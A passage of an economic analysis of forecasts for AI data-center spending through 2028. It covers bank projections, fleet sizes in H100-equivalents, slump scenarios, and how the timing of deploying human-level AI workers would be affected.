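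| TrendForce, October | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | – |
| Capital Economics, November | AI investment | – | slower growth | down about 10% |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related spending | – | $1.4 trillion | nearly flat from early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs, December | AI infrastructure worldwide | $861 billion | $1.34 trillion | $2.01 trillion |

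Forecasts made only months apart differ a lot. UBS forecast that hyperscaler spending would grow 25% in 2027, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. By October, the market research firm TrendForce had raised its forecast for that year from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If forecasters can miss by that much a few months ahead, it would be unwise to rely heavily on their numbers for 2028.

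Morgan Stanley expects a slowdown because chips, land, electricity and labor are scarce and because the companies have already started data centers for the demand they expect through 2029, 华尔街见闻 reported in September. JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to stop growing in early 2028, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026) ("Countdown for the computing boom"). The article also reports that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers.

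Capital Economics, a consulting firm, is the most pessimistic. Its adviser Vicky Redwood calculated that hyperscalers' AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending, according to 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026) ("AI investment to slow next year and may fall 10% in 2028"). She thinks this is possible, but only if AI replaces existing firms and workers much faster than it has so far.

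Goldman Sachs thinks investors expect AI infrastructure spending to peak too early. It forecasts 20 gigawatts of new AI data centers in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* ("AI infrastructure spending may reach $2 trillion in 2028") (2026). But it considers only about 35 of the 57 fairly safe, because builders haven't started on the rest.

Chip sales implied 21 to 26 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, while Amodei had put it at 10 to 15. Goldman's figure of 20 gigawatts is much closer to the range implied by chip sales, which makes it less likely that a large part of the year's chips are sitting in warehouses.

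The table converts the forecasts into rough fleet sizes. It starts from 37.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including 23.5 million added that year, and assumes each new gigawatt holds a third more computing power than one added the year before. The Morgan Stanley row uses the bank's October forecast of 32 new gigawatts in 2027 and 39 in 2028, from 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%* ("New computing capacity to jump 48% in 2027"). Capital Economics gave no growth rate for 2027, so its row assumes 25%.

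| Path | Fleet at the end of 2027 | Fleet at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet grows 2.5-fold a year | 94 million | 234 million |
| Goldman Sachs | 93 million | 213 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 84 million | 160 million |
| Capital Economics | 77 million | 124 million |
| Morgan Stanley's 2027, then additions halve | 84 million | 107 million |
| Additions frozen at the 2026 level | 61 million | 85 million |

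At the end of 2028, the largest fleet is less than three times the smallest, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing power each AI worker needs. If human-level AI arrives in the next two years, a slump will probably affect the initial number of AI workers less than the model's design will.

### If growth only slows

This is what most bank economists expect. JPMorgan economists predict a "benign" slowdown in AI spending in 2027, and economists at Bank of America and Morgan Stanley don't expect a collapse either, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%* (2026) ("US growth to slow in 2027").

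If investment slowed, builders would finish most of the sites they have started. Stephen Brown, an economist at Capital Economics, argues that data centers take so long to build that current projects can continue even while companies cut their plans for new ones, provided customers keep buying more AI services (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). The cuts would reduce capacity later, because companies would start fewer sites in 2027 and 2028.

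Local opposition would cause similar delays. After the elections, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity planned for 2028 would open in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). UBS thought that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. Five gigawatts is 13% of the 39 that Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to add in 2028, so a one-year delay would matter less than the difference between the banks' forecasts.

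Some of the lost spending would have gone to chips that had no electricity to run them. Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centers could be 32 gigawatts short of electricity in 2028, about a third of what developers need. If companies cancelled only the chips they couldn't power, just as many chips would be available to run AI workers.

Computing power can also keep growing quickly while total spending slows. Morgan Stanley's Asian technology team expects spending on AI chips to grow faster than spending on data centers as a whole in 2028. The team cites factories' plans to raise their capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, by about 50% that year, as 金融界 reported in September. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 12% spending growth in 2028 therefore probably understates the growth in chips.

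Few owners would fail in this case. If AI use kept growing faster than the fleet, rents would rise, and the developer of a human-level model would have to pay more to take chips from others. The threshold date would barely move, because the leading labs have already reserved the capacity for their next few training runs. The main effect would be a longer lag. If the fleet reached 84 million in 2027 and then grew 1.5-fold a year, 100 million workers at 6.9 H100-equivalents each would take 3.7 years instead of 2.4.

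### If lenders withdraw while customers keep buying

Credit had already begun to tighten for the weaker borrowers by the fall of 2026. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to a newsletter by Parekh. Some neoclouds, including CoreWeave, were paying as much as 15% interest. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that lenders now check whether a borrower could repay them with income that doesn't depend on the price of computing. A company that only rents out chips fails that test.

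According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, the credit-rating firm Moody's considered the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong in July but warned that their spending could weaken them. Oracle was in a worse position, with another rating firm, S&P, rating it one step above junk, the grade for risky debt that many funds aren't allowed to hold.

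Losing the neoclouds would therefore reduce the world's capacity only slightly. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers to build about 85% of the capacity that they and the neoclouds will add in 2027. If the neoclouds added nothing that year and nobody replaced them, the fleet at the end of 2027 would be about 8% smaller. The harm would fall mostly on developers that depend on these lenders. Google can build from its own profits, while OpenAI relies on Oracle, SoftBank and a guarantee from Nvidia for the Ohio campus. So a withdrawal of credit would delay human-level AI more if OpenAI were about to build it than if Google were.

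Construction would stop at a site without a strong company behind it, at least until someone bought the site. Meta's $30 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana has that backing. Meta sold 80% of the project to an outside investor, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion. But lenders can rely on Meta's promise to rent the site for 20 years, so they have a good reason to let the builders finish.

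Chips that belonged to a failed owner would mostly keep running. OpenAI's data centers drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, and that much electricity costs about $800 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at the low rents of August 2025, about $1.30 an hour, an H100-equivalent earns more than $11,000 a year. Rents could fall 90% from that level and still cover electricity, leaving aside staff and building costs. A bankrupt owner's lenders would therefore lose less by running the chips than by switching them off.

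With demand strong and fewer new chips arriving, rents would rise. Developers with cash could buy failed owners' hardware cheaply, which might increase the share of existing capacity available to whichever of them built human-level AI first. JPMorgan expects much of the money that companies raise in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028, so if lenders stopped lending in 2027, the gap in capacity would appear a year or more later.

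### If customers don't buy enough

The most detailed description of this case comes from TS Lombard, an investment research firm. Its strategist Dario Perkins argued in October that the boom would probably end in early 2028, according to 华尔街见闻. In this scenario, American shares fall by 30%, neoclouds and independent AI developers default, and lenders lose $125 billion to $190 billion. Lower AI spending takes about two percentage points off American output. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI construction will average 3.6% of output between 2025 and 2032. The fleet table halves additions in 2028 because the two-point loss would be more than half of that average.

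Perkins argues that much of the AI industry's revenue is one AI company's spending on another and would shrink as soon as that spending did. To justify the investment, Perkins says, AI revenue would have to reach $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times the present level. Perkins also says that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly start-ups that lose money and depend on venture capital.

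Goldman's figure is much lower. It estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) ("Hyperscalers' AI spending to grow more than 50% next year"). The estimates cover different companies, and breaking even takes less revenue than earning a good return. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, around $100 billion, is below both figures. But sales to the rest of the economy might hold up even if the start-ups failed, since programmers at established companies also use AI heavily.

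If customers stopped buying, developers would cancel unfinished sites much more often than in the other two cases, because stronger companies would have no reason to take over half-built data centers they couldn't fill. Rents would fall, chips would sit idle at neoclouds and then at hyperscalers too, and owners would welcome any tenant.

A collapse in spending could let the developer of human-level AI run more AI workers at first, even though the total fleet would be smaller. Suppose spending collapses in early 2028 and human-level AI arrives at the end of that year. The fleet would have 107 million H100-equivalents, compared with 160 million on Morgan Stanley's path. But with so many chips idle, the developer might get 40% of the fleet within six months instead of 20%. That would give it 43 million, compared with 32 million in the boom. The shortage of new chips would begin to limit the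 number of AI workers only later.

The collapse might also delay human-level AI. At first, a lab with weak sales would have plenty of spare chips for research, as in Amodei's simplified model. But it would still have to pay for them, and investors who had just lost money on AI might stop covering its losses. OpenAI, which already spends far more than it earns, would probably have to cut research quickly. Google could continue, though its shareholders might object. With fewer companies doing the research, human-level AI would probably arrive a year or more later, unless one of them was already close.

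### A shorter lag and a later date

A slump can shorten the lag and still postpone wide use. When hardware is the bottleneck, when 100 million AI workers can start depends on how many chips are running and how efficiently they run. The date training ended makes no difference, as long as it came first.

In the example with frozen purchases and 6.9 H100-equivalents per worker, the fleet becomes big enough to run 100 million AI workers at the start of 2033. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, the lag is 5.0 years. If the slump delays research and human-level AI arrives at the end of 2030, the lag is 2.0 years. That is shorter than the 2.4 years without a slump, but without a slump the fleet would have been big enough by the middle of 2030, two and a half years earlier.

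The lag would be longest if a slump stopped construction but not research. This could happen if small teams found a better way to train models, or if one rich company kept paying for experiments after its competitors had stopped.

### What a bust would leave behind

Optimists often compare AI data centers with the fiber-optic cable that telephone and internet companies laid in the late 1990s, which far exceeded what customers needed. Several of the builders, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002, and new owners got their networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. Much of the cable sat unused for years and later carried the internet's growing traffic. Optimists argue that a crash in AI would likewise hurt investors but leave the world with cheap computing power.

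Chips are a poor comparison to fiber, which lasts for decades and loses little when unused. Engineers can also raise a fiber's capacity without digging it up, by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip's capacity hardly changes after it leaves the factory, except through better software. A chip bought in 2027 and used for three to six years will be retired between 2030 and 2033.

Chips also lose value faster than they wear out. Feeley notes that the rent on an H100 fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or about a third a year. Over the same period, chip owners began spreading the cost over more years in their accounts. Google, for example, uses about six years for servers. A longer accounting life makes each year's profit look better, but it doesn't slow the fall in rents, and a lender that holds chips as security may find them worth less than the loan.

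But rents rose again in early 2026, when chips were scarce, and Anthropic agreed to pay a high price for Colossus 1, which had opened in 2024. Old chips are worth a lot when buyers can't get new ones. If human-level AI arrived within two or three years of a crash, the leftover chips would be very useful, and probably expensive again within weeks of its arrival.

Buildings and power connections are much closer to fiber. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI data center at about $8.2 billion.

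| Part | Cost | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 3–6 years |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | Up to 40 years |
| Extra power supply | $0.4 billion | Decades |

About a third of the money therefore buys things that would still be there a decade after a crash. Feeley expects most of what lenders recover from failed neoclouds to come from sites that already have electricity, and little from the chips.

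Building the site takes most of the time needed to add data-center capacity. A gigawatt site typically takes two years or more to build, while Oracle filled the first Abilene building with working chips in about four months. A developer could therefore refill empty buildings that already have power with new chips in months. Goldman forecasts that companies will add 55 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2026 and 2027. Even if all their chips were worthless by the early 2030s, the sites would give a later boom a head start of about two years.

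Buildings can also become outdated. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many older data centers can't house today's high-power AI racks without extensive work. The next generation of racks may outgrow today's sites in the same way, although a site's grid connection will keep its value even if the building is outdated.

Chip factories would be the other limit. If computing power per gigawatt rises by a third each year, refilling 55 gigawatts would take more H100-equivalents than the whole fleet had at the end of 2027. Manufacturers are adding packaging capacity now because they have orders. If the orders stopped for several years, manufacturers would stop expanding and perhaps close some lines, and the empty buildings could not be refilled until production picked up again.
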